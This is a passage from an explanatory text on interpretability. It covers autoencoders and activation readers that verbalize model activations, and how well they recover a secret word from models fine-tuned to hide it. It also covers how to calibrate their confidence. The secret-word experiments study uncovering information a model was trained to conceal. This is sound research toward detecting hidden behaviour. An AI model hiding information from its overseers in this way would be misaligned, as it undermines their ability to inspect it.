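Autoencoders learn from activations of real text, so they have no more training on differences between activations than an untrained reader has. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested four released autoencoders on word analogies such as "king − man + woman". The descriptions named the expected fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. To check that the verbalizer wasn't just naming a word related to one of the added words, they looked at analogies where the third word's activation alone never produced the answer. The combined vector still produced it in 77% to 82% of these cases.

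These rates are much higher than ZeroCap's roughly 30% on its analogies, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In both cases, success on analogies may not carry over to plain differences, because the combined vector in an analogy still resembles an ordinary activation and a plain difference doesn't.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also described plain differences between models hiding a secret word and the original models. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, and further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results for models left out of that training. But for one model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was wrong. By the odds formula used earlier, seeing "book" could then raise the odds that it was right by a factor of at most 1/0.4 = 2.5, even if it appeared in every description where it was right. For a word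 that appeared in only 1% of the descriptions where it was wrong, the factor could be as high as 100. Training had left this verbalizer with a strong prior toward "book", much as "apple" dominated Qwen's wrong guesses about injected concepts.

### How much confidence to place in an answer

A reader's tendencies would do less harm if its output showed which answers were uncertain. A calibrated confidence score would show this, because answers given with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their readers to indicate uncertainty, and they report that the readers often answer even when confidence is low.

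In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of estimating a reader's confidence on the secret-word task, using four readers with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Asking a reader to state its confidence as a number was useless. One reader's stated confidence was 100% for both a correct answer and a wrong one, and was higher on average when the reader was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, and was the best calibrated of the methods for free text. It gave 75% for the same correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

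The most accurate method was to list all twenty possible words and compare the probabilities $p(w)$ that the reader assigns to them:

$$\text{confidence in } w = \frac{p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(w')}$$

Suppose the reader gives "secret" a probability of 0.5, "moon" 0.2 and "gold" 0.05. In free text it will probably answer "secret", which is too generic to help. If "moon" and "gold" are the only candidates, it answers "moon" with a confidence of 0.2/0.25 = 80%. Restricting answers to a list of candidates raised every reader's accuracy, and more than doubled it in one case, without changing the reader's weights. Torrielli and colleagues think most of the gain comes from excluding generic words that outrank the right one. So even a trained reader often ranks the right word above the other candidates but gives a different answer in free text.

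This method always returns a word from the list, even when the right one is missing. For a vector that nobody has named, the researcher has to guess the candidates first, which decoding vectors into text was meant to avoid.
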